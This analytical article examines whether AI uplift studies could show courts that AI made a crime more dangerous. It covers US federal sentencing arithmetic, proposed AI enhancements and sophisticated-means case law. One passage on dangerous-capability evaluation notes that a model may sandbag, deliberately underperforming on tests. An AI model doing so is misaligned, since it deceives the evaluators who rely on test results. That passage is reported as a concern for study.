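# Can AI capability uplift studies show courts when AI made a crime more dangerous?

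## How sentences are calculated and what an uplift study is

AI capability uplift studies measure how far access to an AI system changes what people can do. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers run them, largely to learn whether a new model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. In 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it would seek longer sentences for crimes that AI had made "significantly more dangerous". A prosecutor who makes that argument needs evidence of what the AI added, and uplift studies are the obvious place to look for it. But this research has little to do with criminal courts, and any evidence from it would have to fit the way federal sentences are calculated.

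### The arithmetic of a federal sentence

A US federal judge decides a sentence in two steps, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 1* (2025). The judge first uses the federal sentencing guidelines to calculate a recommended range of months. The judge then weighs that range with the other factors Congress lists in the sentencing statute, including the circumstances of the offense and the defendant's history, and imposes a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve the purposes of punishment. The Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch, writes the guidelines and revises them in most years.

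The judge first uses the crime of conviction to find the right guideline in Chapter Two of the manual, which sets a base offense level on a scale from 1 to 43. The same guideline lists specific offense characteristics, which are facts about how the person committed the crime that raise or lower the level. The Commission's *Proposed Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) reprints the drug trafficking guideline, which adds two levels for possessing a gun or other dangerous weapon. In fraud, the size of the loss can add up to 30 levels. A separate increase applies to fraud by sophisticated means, which the Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) defines as especially complex or intricate conduct in carrying out or hiding the offense.

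The judge next makes the general adjustments in Chapter Three, which apply across types of crime and concern the victim, the defendant's role in the offense, and obstruction of justice. One adjustment raises the offense level for a person who abused a position of trust or used a special skill. Judges seldom apply it. The Commission's *Sentenced Individuals Receiving Chapter Three Guideline Adjustments* lists 1,077 people who received it in fiscal 2025, or 1.8% of the total. A defendant who accepts responsibility gets a reduction. The judge then scores prior convictions to place the defendant in one of six criminal history categories, and uses a table to find the sentencing range for that category and offense level.

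Increases in the offense level add together unless a guideline says otherwise, even when a single act triggers two of them. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's example, a robber who shoots a police officer gets one increase for the injury and another because the victim is an officer.

Take a first offender whose fraud cost the victims $1 million. The base level for fraud is 7 where the statute allows 20 years or more in prison and 6 otherwise, a split that goes back at least to the Commission's *2005 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2005). Suppose the lower figure applies. The loss adds 14 levels, both under the loss table in the 2025 manual and under the inflation-adjusted one in the Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which carry an effective date of November 1, 2026. That makes level 20, and with no other adjustments the range in the lowest criminal history category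 is 33 to 41 months. One more finding worth two levels brings the total to 22 and the range to 41 to 51 months. The finding costs the defendant 8 months at the bottom of the range and 10 at the top. (The two ranges meet at 41 months, so a judge with exactly that figure in mind could impose it either way.)

The price of two levels depends on where the defendant starts. In the lowest criminal history category it runs as follows.

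| Starting level | Range in months | Range two levels higher | Added months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10–16 | 15–21 | 5 |
| 20 | 33–41 | 41–51 | 8 to 10 |
| 30 | 97–121 | 121–151 | 24 to 30 |
| 36 | 188–235 | 235–293 | 47 to 58 |

From the middle of the sentencing table upward, adding two levels raises the recommended range by about a quarter. Lower in the table, it can also change the kind of sentence. At level 12, the guidelines let a judge replace up to half of the minimum prison term with home detention or community confinement, while at level 14 they recommend only imprisonment.

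The Commission adopts new enhancements, sometimes on an order from Congress, and needs at least four votes to do so. Amendments normally take effect in November unless Congress stops them. The terms of an enhancement also need a meaning that judges can apply, and the Commission has had trouble with this before. In 1990 Congress ordered an offense level two levels higher for "smokable crystal methamphetamine" without defining the term. According to its 2025 proposals, the Commission struggled with the definition and settled on a chemical test that included a purity of at least 80%. High purity once indicated that a trafficker was near the top of the distribution chain. Now the drug's average purity is 95.2% for high-level suppliers and 93.3% for employees of drug organizations, so purity is almost no guide to an offender's role. A two-level increase for AI could likewise fail to distinguish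 between offenders if what it measured became common to nearly all of them.

### A range that advises

The guideline range bound judges until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker*, a drug case, in 2005. A jury had convicted Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute, after hearing evidence that he had 92.5 grams. The guideline range for that offense was 210 to 262 months. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to 360 months to life, and the judge imposed 360 months.

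The Supreme Court held that this violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial, because the longer sentence rested on facts the jury had not found. As a remedy, a different majority of the Court struck out the provision that made the guidelines mandatory, rather than requiring juries to decide every such fact. Judges therefore still find the facts behind an enhancement themselves, and the resulting range is advisory.

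The guideline range is advisory but carries a good deal of weight. Judges must still calculate it correctly, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) calls the guidelines the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence. According to the Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, 51.5% of 66,036 sentences in fiscal 2025 fell within the range. About 44% fell below it, more than half of those with the prosecution's support, and fewer than 5% went above.

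The manual used to list reasons for sentencing outside the range, called departures. The Commission removed them in November 2025, and a judge who wants to go higher or lower now does so by a "variance" under the sentencing statute. A judge can therefore already give a defendant more time because AI made the crime worse, even without an AI enhancement. But upward variances are uncommon, at 4.4% of cases in fiscal 2025. An enhancement would raise the range for every defendant who met its terms, and it would require the judge to decide whether each defendant did.

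### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials

Researchers use the term "dangerous-capability evaluation" for any test of whether an AI system can do, or help with, seriously harmful tasks. The term covers quite different kinds of study, some of which involve no human user.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to the model alone. The score shows what the model can produce, and other researchers can repeat the test quickly and cheaply. Sometimes specialists mark the answers. Google, for example, asked domain experts to assess whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such experts serve as measuring instruments, judging the output without showing what a person could have done with it. They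 add that a model may "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability during a test.

In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and test a model's safeguards by trying one approach after another to get harmful output. The exercise usually stops once the harmful text appears. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, red-teamers do not establish whether a user could act on the text, and they rarely check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

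An uplift trial addresses both points. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI system, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines these experiments as randomized controlled trials that measure the causal effect of AI access or use on an outcome. Random assignment lets researchers estimate that effect because, in a well-run trial, the two groups differ, apart from chance, only in whether they had the AI. If 30 of 100 people complete the task with AI and 20 of 100 complete it without, the best estimate is that AI raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. The task is often a proxy, a safe substitute for the harmful one, because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a pathogen or rob someone.

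AI developers use all these methods to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to add. Vaccaro and colleagues collect some of the commitments behind this work, including OpenAI's to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic's to identify whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. Such commitments concern everyone who might misuse a model and were never meant to establish what one user did with it.

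That purpose also affects the statistics. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and they accept the usual threshold for a finding, which chance alone would cross in 1 trial out of 20. They also advise against strict corrections for testing many outcomes at once. This is sensible for a company deciding on a safeguard, but at sentencing a false alarm means extra months in prison, so a court has reason to weigh the two mistakes differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a much stricter threshold of 1 in 200 for new causal claims, so a trial could satisfy one set of 2026 recommendations and fail the other.

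### What "uplift" means

Laboratories and research fields use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares several definitions. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, count any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reserved the term "uplift studies" for work on how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic has a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does not define a method. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has applied it to one model version's improvement over another. That last sense is very different from the others, because a new model can far outscore its predecessor on a test and still add nothing to what a person could already do.

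Academic papers also use "uplift" inconsistently. Some use it interchangeably with "treatment effect" or "gain", although a treatment effect can be zero or negative and "uplift" suggests improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues define "harmful capability uplift" as what a user gains beyond what is already available from documents, search engines and ordinary software.

For sentencing, "uplift" should mean the change that access to an AI system causes in what people can do or how well they do it. This change can be positive, zero, or negative. Its size depends on the baseline, which is the situation without the AI system that researchers use for comparison. The same chatbot might give a large uplift compared with textbooks but hardly any compared with internet search.

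Many sentencing enhancements need no baseline. If there was a gun at a drug deal, for example, the judge does not have to ask how the deal would have gone without it. A rule about crimes that AI made more dangerous is harder to apply, because the judge must compare the crime with the one this defendant would have committed without AI. Uplift trials make a similar comparison, but between groups of volunteers, often on a proxy task. It is unclear whether such a trial can support the finding about one defendant and one crime that a two-level increase in the offense level would require.

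## What AI sentencing rules ask a court to find

Whether a court needs evidence of uplift depends on the wording of the rule. Some of the rules that prosecutors and lawmakers have put forward since 2024 apply whenever the defendant used AI, which a prosecutor might prove with a chat log. A federal proposal of December 2025 would have covered defendants who used new technology in an unusual way, which a prosecutor might prove by showing what ordinary people do with the same software. Other rules apply only if AI made the crime worse. These are the only ones that call for evidence of uplift, because the court must decide how the crime would have gone without AI.

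### Crimes that AI made worse

The phrase "significantly more dangerous" comes from Lisa Monaco, then the second-ranking official in the US Justice Department. In a February 2024 speech at Oxford, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, she announced that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences, where they could, for offenses that the misuse of AI had made significantly more dangerous. The Department would ask for changes to the existing sentencing enhancements if they proved inadequate. Monaco compared AI with a firearm, and did so again in Munich the same week. Temple-Raston (2024), in *Using AI in a cyberattack?*, reported from Munich that the policy was part of an effort to deter criminals.

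The policy was an instruction to prosecutors and gave judges no new power. In her speech, Monaco did not explain how much extra danger is "significant", what kinds of danger count, or what a court should compare the crime with. A law firm complained on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, that the speech gave little guidance on how the plan would work in practice.

Another part of the speech helps explain why the policy covered only crimes that AI had made more dangerous. Monaco cited Judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued in 1996 that the internet needed no separate body of law, any more than horses need a "Law of the Horse". Monaco took the same view of AI, remarking that identity theft using AI is still identity theft. If that is right, using AI does not in itself justify more punishment, and it should matter only when it changes how dangerous the crime is.

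Italy has enacted a sentencing rule that depends partly on the effect of using AI. Law 132 of 2025 added to the Italian criminal code an aggravating circumstance that can raise the sentence by up to a third for offenses committed by means of AI systems. It applies only if the AI was an insidious means of committing the crime, because of its nature or how the offender used it, if its use hindered public or private defense, or if it aggravated the consequences of the crime.

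The clause about consequences is close to Monaco's test, since a judge cannot tell whether AI aggravated the consequences without some idea of what they would otherwise have been. It is also narrower, because AI may make a plot more dangerous, but if police stop the plot in time, there are no consequences to aggravate. The clause about hindering defense also requires a comparison. But a prosecutor can avoid the question of effect by arguing that the AI was an insidious means. A cloned voice that deceives a victim is an obvious candidate, and a court could decide this by looking at how the deception worked, without estimating how often such calls succeed with and without AI.

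### Any use of AI

Five months after the Oxford speech, the Justice Department asked for a rule that would not require AI to have made the crime more dangerous. Its annual report to the Sentencing Commission, dated July 15, 2024, restated Monaco's policy and recommended that the Commission consider a new Chapter Three enhancement for defendants who used AI while committing an offense, preparing for it, or trying to avoid arrest (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024). The Department did not propose how many levels the enhancement should add.

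The Department distinguished the new enhancement from those that judges already apply. The sophisticated-means enhancement covers only sophisticated conduct in offenses sentenced under the fraud guideline, while the new one would cover every federal offense and even the simplest use of AI. The special-skill adjustment requires a skill, while the new one would apply whether or not using the AI took any. The request did not require that the AI had helped, so on its face it would cover a bank robber who asked a chatbot for the branch's opening hours.

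The Department was concerned that AI can make crimes easier to commit, amplify their harm, and help offenders delay or avoid detection. It added that in areas such as cybercrime and election security the damage can reach beyond individual victims. These concerns are all about AI's effects, but the proposed rule would not have required a court to find that AI had any effect in the case before it. The Department acknowledged that the impact of AI would need further study and argued that an enhancement would meanwhile send "a valuable early signal".

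In the same letter, the Department gave better support for its request for longer sentences for gun offenders who fit pistols with devices that turn them into machine guns. It explained that such a device lets a shooter empty a large magazine with one pull of the trigger and makes the gun harder to control, and it cited a rise of nearly 50% in recorded automatic gunfire in a single year. It offered no figures of this kind for AI.

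State legislators have proposed similar rules. Arizona's 2024 bill SB 1599 covered even possession of AI. Georgia's SB 9, which failed in January 2026, and Michigan's HB 4667 also made the use of AI the decisive fact.

A possession rule makes some sense for guns, but the sentencing increase for having a weapon in a drug case does not apply if the weapon clearly had nothing to do with the offense. The guidelines give the example of an unloaded hunting rifle in a closet. Most people who carry a phone now also carry an AI system, so a possession rule for AI would apply to almost everyone unless it had a similar exception.

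"Use" also needs a definition. The guidelines once defined it strictly for violent felons who used body armor in another felony. The offender had to have actively employed the armor as protection from gunfire or bartered with it, and armor lying in a car trunk did not count. The U.S. Sentencing Commission chose to delete this provision in 2026, along with 25 others that courts had not applied in five years. A comparable definition for AI might cover having a chatbot write a scam message, but not merely having a chatbot open on a laptop.

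The main bill of this type in Congress is the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025. It sets separate penalties for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, money laundering and the impersonation of federal officials when the offender acts "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". "Assistance" suggests that the AI must have contributed something, but the bill does not specify how much.

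The bill's penalties are less dramatic than its title suggests. It would increase fines but keep the existing maximum prison terms of 20 years for mail and wire fraud and 30 for bank fraud. It also does not direct the Sentencing Commission to raise offense levels. Its findings describe cases in which people used AI to imitate the voices of the White House chief of staff and the secretary of state, but do not compare these imitations with what a human mimic could have achieved.

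Another federal bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, would create a new crime instead of adding to the punishment for old ones. It would prohibit digital impersonation, by AI or other technical means, with intent to defraud, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). A court would have to decide whether the defendant did this, but not whether the AI made the fraud more likely to succeed.

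Congress has not always treated a crime as worse when it involves AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or "digital forgeries", a term that includes AI fakes. According to the Federal Register (2025), the maximum sentence for publishing is the same for both types, but the maximum for threatening to publish is lower for forgeries, at 18 months rather than two years if the victim is an adult and 30 months rather than three years if the victim is a minor. A general enhancement for using AI would instead make the use of AI a reason for a longer sentence.

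### Unusual use of technology

The Sentencing Commission published a different idea in December 2025. It had received complaints that judges were treating commonplace technology as "sophisticated means". The Justice Department had also asked it to consider merging the existing provisions on sophisticated conduct into one broader Chapter Three adjustment. These provisions appear in five guidelines on fraud, money laundering, tax and customs offenses.

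The Commission offered two options in the Federal Register. The first would have deleted the five provisions and created a general two-level adjustment for sophisticated means in any type of crime, possibly with a minimum offense level of 12. The second would have kept the provisions where they were and given them a common definition. Both options defined sophistication as more complexity than is typical for the offense, which a defendant could achieve by using "advanced or emerging technologies".

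The Commission suggested two alternative wordings to limit that phrase. The defendant would have to use the technology either "in ways not routinely employed by everyday users" or in a more specialized, elaborate or unusual way than an ordinary user would. Neither wording mentioned AI. When it published the text, the Commission was still asking the public what should count as an advanced or emerging technology and how a defendant must use it.

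This rule would have required the judge to compare the defendant with other users of the same technology. The relevant evidence would be surveys, product records or testimony about what people normally do with it. An uplift trial makes a different comparison and does not supply this evidence. If a trial found that a popular voice-cloning app doubled the success rate of a phone scam, that would be strong evidence that the app is dangerous, but no evidence that the defendant used it in an unusual way.

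In its comment on the *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm that favors free enterprise, objected to the technology clause. It supported the proposal's attention to conduct that increases the scale of a crime or makes it hard to detect, because such crimes are worse for victims and society. But it saw no reason to punish novelty, and warned that an open-ended clause might lengthen the sentence of a fraudster who drove a newly fuel-efficient car. If the Commission had AI in mind, the Foundation argued, it should name AI and explain why AI makes a difference.

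The objection has merit, although the proposal was slightly stricter than the car example implies. Driving an efficient car to a crime is an ordinary way to use it and would add little complexity. Still, the clause did not require the unusual technology to have made the crime any worse. The definition mentioned greater scale and difficulty of detection only as things that sophisticated means are "often used" to achieve.

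### Easy proof or a close fit

One rule can cover conduct that another does not. The cases below are hypothetical, and each assumes a defendant already convicted of fraud.

| What the defendant did | Rule about any use | Rule about effect | Rule about unusual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a chatbot correct the spelling in one scam email | Applies | Very unlikely to apply | Does not apply |
| Cloned a grandson's voice with a popular app to deceive his grandmother | Applies | Applies if an ordinary call would have been much less likely to work | Probably does not apply |
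| Built an elaborate AI system for a scam that would have worked as well without it | Applies | Does not apply | Probably applies |

The case for a rule that covers any use of AI is mostly practical. A judge can apply it quickly, without experts or a dispute about what might have happened without AI, and two judges with the same facts are likely to agree. People can also understand it in advance, which matters if the purpose is deterrence.

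An enhancement that depends on a fact prosecutors can rarely prove may hardly be used. The Justice Department's 2024 letter discusses a two-level enhancement that took effect in November 2023 for dealers who passed off fentanyl as a legitimate drug while deliberately avoiding knowledge of what it was. Courts had applied it to one defendant by the end of the year, though it had been in effect for only two months. The Department blamed the wording, which required proof that the dealer had "represented" or "marketed" the pills as genuine, when many dealers say nothing and rely on the pills' appearance.

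However, a rule that covers any use of AI gives the same increase for correcting a spelling mistake as for cloning a voice, whatever the AI contributed. Like the purity test for methamphetamine, it would also become less informative as AI spread into search engines, email and office software. A rule that needs correcting in its most common cases is a poor one, even if, as its supporters could reply, every enhancement is somewhat crude and a judge can still go below the range in a trivial case.

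The deterrence argument also requires someone to judge AI's effect, even if no court does. A penalty for using AI gives criminals a reason to commit the same crimes by other means. That switch protects the public only if AI makes the crimes more dangerous or more numerous.

A rule based on the AI's effect excludes trivial cases, because using AI to correct a few words does not make a fraud significantly more dangerous. It also stays closer to the Justice Department's own reasons for punishing AI-assisted crime more heavily. However, it requires the court to decide what would have happened without the AI. There is no record of that, and the available evidence will often be about other people.

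An experienced hacker who could have broken into the same network without AI gets no increase, because the AI added little, while a beginner who could not have done it alone gets the full increase. People who think a sentence should reflect the defendant's own blameworthiness may find this backwards. It is easier to defend if the aim is to discourage uses of AI that add danger, because AI made the beginner's crime possible.

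The rule about unusual use would again distinguish the expert from the beginner in a different way, by how far each departed from ordinary practice rather than by how much each relied on AI. This suits a sentencing system that treats elaborate planning as a sign of greater guilt. But unusual use is a weak guide to danger, as the voice-cloning case shows, and the rule would cover fewer cases as each technique became common. Cloning a voice may have been unusual in 2020, but once millions of people can do it on a phone, a court would have trouble calling it unusual.

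### What became of the federal proposals

The U.S. Sentencing Commission needs three votes to publish a proposed amendment and four to adopt it (*Proposed Amendments for Amendment Cycle*, 2025). The comment period for the December 2025 proposals closed on February 10, 2026. When the Commission met on April 16, it had five voting members and two empty seats, so any two members could have blocked an amendment.

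The transcript of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Meeting* (2026) shows that members voted on seven amendments and passed them all. The amendments dealt with fentanyl, inflation, cases with multiple counts, rarely used provisions, sentencing options, recent legislation and technical corrections. Nobody moved to adopt either option on sophisticated means, and the members gave no reason for leaving them out. The Commission's news release does not list sophisticated means among the highlights.

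Some accounts of the meeting are misleading on this point. The law firm Benesch (2026) told its clients that the Commission had adopted the proposed package "without modification", but the transcript contradicts this. Bishop (2026), in *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*, correctly reported that the sophisticated-means proposal was not adopted, but said it would have eliminated the enhancement. The proposal's first option would have moved the enhancement to Chapter Three and extended it to all offenses. Neither option passed, so the older provisions and their definition of sophisticated means remain in place.

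At the same meeting, the Commission voted to publish a proposed Chapter Three adjustment, with several tiers, for offenses involving drones. Congress had ordered it, in a defense law for fiscal year 2026, to "substantially increase" the sentencing range for all offenses involving the use of a drone. Congress could order the same for AI, and the Commission would then have to write a rule whether or not anyone had shown that AI made the typical offense more dangerous. That rule would be harder to draft, because a drone is a distinct object that few people use by accident, while someone can use AI without noticing, simply by searching the web.

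The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Final Priorities for Amendment Cycle* (2026), issued in August for the cycle that ends in May 2027, mentions neither AI nor sophisticated means. Its five items are a broad evaluation of the guidelines as they approach their 40th anniversary, a review of the Commission's own procedures, new legislation and case law, disagreements between the appeals courts, and miscellaneous issues. The Commission could return to AI under any of these items except the procedural review, but there is no sign that it intends to.

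What happened to Monaco's policy is less clear. In a later summary of its work on AI, the U.S. Department of Justice listed both the instruction to prosecutors and its pursuit of an enhancement specific to AI misuse. After the administration changed, the Department issued *Interim Policy Changes Regarding Charging, Sentencing, And Immigration Enforcement* (2025) on January 21, 2025. This memorandum rescinded any earlier charging and sentencing policy inconsistent with its own. It named four rescinded documents, which did not include the AI policy.

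The AI policy also does not obviously conflict with the memorandum, which tells prosecutors to pursue the most serious offenses they can readily prove, including those with the heaviest guideline recommendations. A policy of seeking longer sentences is consistent with that instruction. The words "readily provable" may be a larger obstacle, at least in spirit, to an argument that depends on what would have happened without AI. The Department has moved Monaco's speech to its online archive, with a notice that the information may be outdated, but archiving a speech does not revoke a policy. At most, the record shows that the Department announced the policy, tried to obtain an enhancement to go with it, and has neither clearly withdrawn nor renewed it.

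Prosecutors don't need a special policy to argue that AI made a crime worse, so the uncertainty matters less in court than it might seem. No guideline was written for that argument, but they can ask the judge for a variance or try to show that the defendant's use of AI satisfies an enhancement the Commission wrote for other conduct.

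## How courts decide that an offender used sophisticated means

Of the enhancements that judges already apply, the one for sophisticated means comes closest to covering fraud by AI. A month after Monaco's speech, VonCannon (2024), in *How Harsher Penalties For AI Crimes May Work In Practice*, applied it to a real case from Hong Kong. Scammers had held a video call with deepfakes of a company's chief financial officer and other staff, and employees sent them more than $25 million. VonCannon, a former federal prosecutor, calculated a range of 78 to 97 months for the ringleader without the enhancement and 97 to 121 months with it. (The calculation uses a base level of 6. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years, so the base level should be 7, and the ranges become 87 to 108 and 108 to 135 months.)

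VonCannon added that the employees might not have sent the money without the deepfakes. That is a claim about uplift, but to apply the enhancement, the judge has to decide how complex the fraud was, not whether it would have failed without AI.

### What the rule requires

In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025), the fraud guideline adds two levels for a crime committed by sophisticated means if the defendant was intentionally responsible for the sophisticated part. The commentary defines sophisticated means as "especially complex or especially intricate" conduct. Under that standard, hiding assets or transactions through fictitious entities, corporate shells or offshore accounts ordinarily qualifies, as does running a telemarketing fraud from an office in one jurisdiction while the callers work in another. These examples all involve arranging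 people, companies and money, and none depends on a particular technology.

The enhancement also sets a minimum offense level of 12. If the level is still below 12 after the two-level increase, the judge raises it to 12, which can matter far more than the two levels. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers gives an example in its *Comments to the US Sentencing Commission on Proposed 2025-2026 Amendments* (2026). A first offender whose theft caused a loss of less than $6,500 is at level 6, where the recommended range is 0 to 6 months and the judge can impose probation. A finding of sophisticated means moves this person up six levels, to a range of 10 to 16 months.

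Until 2015, a defendant could receive the increase if the offense as a whole involved sophisticated means. Some courts therefore gave it to minor participants in elaborate schemes without asking what they had done themselves. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 792* added the requirement that the sophistication come from the defendant's own intentional conduct, which the Commission said better reflects how blameworthy the person is. A judge must now decide both whether the scheme was sophisticated and whether this defendant was responsible for the sophistication.

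### Comparison with an ordinary offense

All fraud involves deception, and most of it involves some concealment, so judges look for something more. Judge Posner (2001) explained this standard in *United States v. Kontny*, a tax case under a similar provision on "sophisticated concealment". The Kontnys owned an equipment business and hid their workers' overtime pay from the tax authorities. They paid overtime with separate checks, sometimes combined it with expense reimbursements, and programmed their computer to record the payments as something other than wages. The scheme lasted at least ten years, until a worker reported them during a labor dispute.

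Posner considered the Kontnys sophisticated compared with a shopkeeper who takes cash from the register and hides it in a shoebox under the bed, but not compared with a tax cheat whose scheme does not depend on more than two dozen employees keeping quiet. The court upheld the increase because the Kontnys had done more to hide their crime than tax fraud inherently requires. Posner thought they did not have to go far beyond that minimum, because the increase added only about six months.

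The opinion also justifies the enhancement on the ground that an offender who is harder to catch can expect to profit more from the crime, and so needs a heavier sentence to be deterred as much as the average offender. This reasoning comes close to a theory of danger, and a study of whether AI helps criminals avoid detection would be relevant to it. But the test Posner adopted depends on the offender's efforts to conceal the crime, not on how well they worked. The court did not estimate how much the second checks had reduced the Kontnys' chance of being caught.

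The court also had little data on the ordinary offense. The Kontnys argued that the government hardly ever prosecuted tax frauds simpler than theirs, so theirs could not be unusually sophisticated. Posner replied that the right comparison was with the average criminal tax fraud as the Commission saw it in 1987, when it wrote the guideline. The court relied largely on the government's lawyer to describe earlier prosecutions, and the defense did not contradict that account.

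The date of the baseline could matter a great deal for AI. A judge may find a deepfake fraud extraordinary compared with the frauds of past decades, however common deepfakes have become, but may soon find it routine compared with current frauds. Posner's reasoning supports the older baseline, although a technique can be new without being complex.

Judges do not require much complexity. Clifton (2013), in *United States v. Jennings*, upheld the increase for two business owners who took more than $2.5 million from their company through a single bank account. They named the account "Ecologic", after a real supplier called Eco-Logic Environmental Engineering, so that payments to themselves looked like payments for machinery. They argued that they had used no shell companies or offshore accounts and had opened the account under one owner's real name and social security number. Clifton answered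 that a scheme can be sophisticated even if it is simpler than the examples in the commentary or was not especially likely to stay hidden.

The prosecution still has to show what the offender did that was out of the ordinary. In *United States v. Ghaddar* (2012), the owner of several tobacco stores left cash sales off his tax forms and used some of the cash to pay employees and suppliers. The Seventh Circuit agreed with him that this was not, by itself, a particularly elaborate way to evade taxes. But he had also sent much of the cash, more than $60 million, to bank accounts in Lebanon, and the court affirmed the increase.

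In *United States v. Adepoju* (2014), Judge Gregory rejected a sentence increase for a man who had planned a bank fraud using a stolen identity and two forged checks, for $28,000 and $70,500. The man gave the checks to an informant, who passed them to the police. Nobody knew how he had obtained the victim's name, birth date and social security number. The sentencing judge had reasoned that, without evidence of an easy source such as an internet search, the method must have been sophisticated.

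Gregory held that this wrongly made the defendant disprove sophistication, when the government must prove it. Neither the record nor common sense suggested that only sophisticated methods could yield such information, and forged checks and a stolen identity are ordinary tools of bank fraud. By the same logic, a prosecutor does not prove sophistication just by showing that a defendant possessed a voice-cloning program and planned to use it. The prosecutor would also need evidence of how the defendant used the program and what was especially complex about it.

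### Schemes made of simple steps

A scheme can count as sophisticated even if each step was simple. *United States v. Ghertler* (Judge Martin, 2010) may be the nearest precedent for fraud with a cloned voice. Jonathan Ghertler called large companies and law firms, posing as one of their senior officials, and asked for an urgent payment, usually to settle a fictitious lawsuit. He defrauded 14 of them using nothing more advanced than a telephone, a fax machine and the internet.

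The court called it "a close question" but let the increase stand. Martin pointed to Ghertler's extensive research on the companies, his forged documents, the couriers who did not know they were carrying stolen money, and the transfers through other people's accounts. The list does not include how convincing he sounded on the telephone. An AI voice would have improved the part of the fraud that counted least toward the finding. (The court also struck out a separate increase for abusing a position of trust, because pretending to be an executive had not created a relationship of trust with the victims.)

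Repetition can also make a scheme sophisticated. In *United States v. Cacho Medina*, an unpublished Eleventh Circuit decision from May 2026, a group used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits. They submitted at least 47 applications to 16 states in the names of 33 people, using several email addresses and one member's former home as a mailing address. They obtained $169,825 in about five months, and investigators found the scheme roughly a year later only because they were looking into another fraud.

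None of this required unusual skill or technology, and the Eleventh Circuit accepted that the individual acts were not necessarily sophisticated. It still upheld the finding that the scheme as a whole was sophisticated, because the conduct was repetitive and coordinated and had avoided detection for a long time. The court also treated the length of the scheme and the size of the loss as highly relevant. This ties the enhancement more closely to danger, since longer schemes that take more money do more harm. It also makes the term "especially complex" rather loose, and the size of the loss already raises the offense level under the loss table.

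In the same case, the judges looked at what each of the two defendants had done. They upheld the increase for Betsy Cacho Medina because she had led the scheme and had caused the others' acts through her instructions, even if she never filed an application herself. Rodney Choute lived in the house where police found the evidence, but nothing concrete showed what he had done in the benefits fraud, so the court vacated his sentence and sent the case back. It had done the same in 2025 for a defendant named Buchanan, whose only known part in a check fraud was cashing counterfeit checks with superglue on the fingertips to avoid leaving prints. The Federal Docket's *United States v. Buchanan* (2025) attributes that result to the 2015 amendment.

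Appeals courts usually defer to the sentencing judge on these questions, so their decisions show only what a judge is allowed to find. In one case, the Ninth Circuit (2017) wrote that it was "compelled to affirm" because it could not call the application of the enhancement illogical, implausible or unsupported by the record. Another judge could probably have refused the increase in Ghertler's case and been upheld on appeal too. For defendants who use AI, the sentence may therefore depend heavily on how impressive the technology seems to the judge.

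The evidence in these cases consists of bank records, seized documents, text messages and testimony. At Ghertler's five-day hearing, the judge heard from investigators, company officials and three of the couriers, mostly about which frauds he had committed. The opinion does not discuss how often calls like his succeed, and it did not need to. A judge can see from the record that someone forged documents and recruited couriers, even without knowing how the fraud would have gone otherwise.

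### The December 2025 definition

In December 2025, the Commission proposed, but did not adopt, a definition that would have lowered the threshold from "especially complex" conduct to anything more complex than is typical for the offense. An earlier version of the tax guideline had a similar test, which covered conduct more complex than "a routine tax-evasion case", according to the manual's record of amendments, *Appendix C* (2003). The Commission later replaced it with the stricter "especially complex" wording, and by 2001 some commenters were complaining that trial courts had applied the old test almost routinely. Courts might have applied the proposed "typical" test almost routinely too.

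The proposal did not specify what a typical fraud looks like, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission asked the public whether it should. NACDL objected that without such a baseline, each judge would apply a personal standard and similar defendants would receive different sentences. It also argued that defendants would have to show that their methods were normal, with little evidence beyond anecdotes. The proposed text did not shift the burden of proof to defendants, and *Adepoju* suggests that an appeals court would correct a judge who openly did so. But NACDL is right that data on typical methods is lacking, and prosecutors lack it too. The current rule has the same weakness, although the word "especially" excludes many borderline cases.

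NACDL also doubted that judges could recognize an unusual use of emerging technology. It noted that federal judges averaged about 68 years old in 2024, while the median age of defendants sentenced to prison was 35 in 2021. This argument is not strong, because either side can call a witness who knows the technology. NACDL's better argument is that technology changes quickly. A method that was unusual at the time of the crime may be ordinary by sentencing, perhaps two years later, and the proposal did not specify which date counts.

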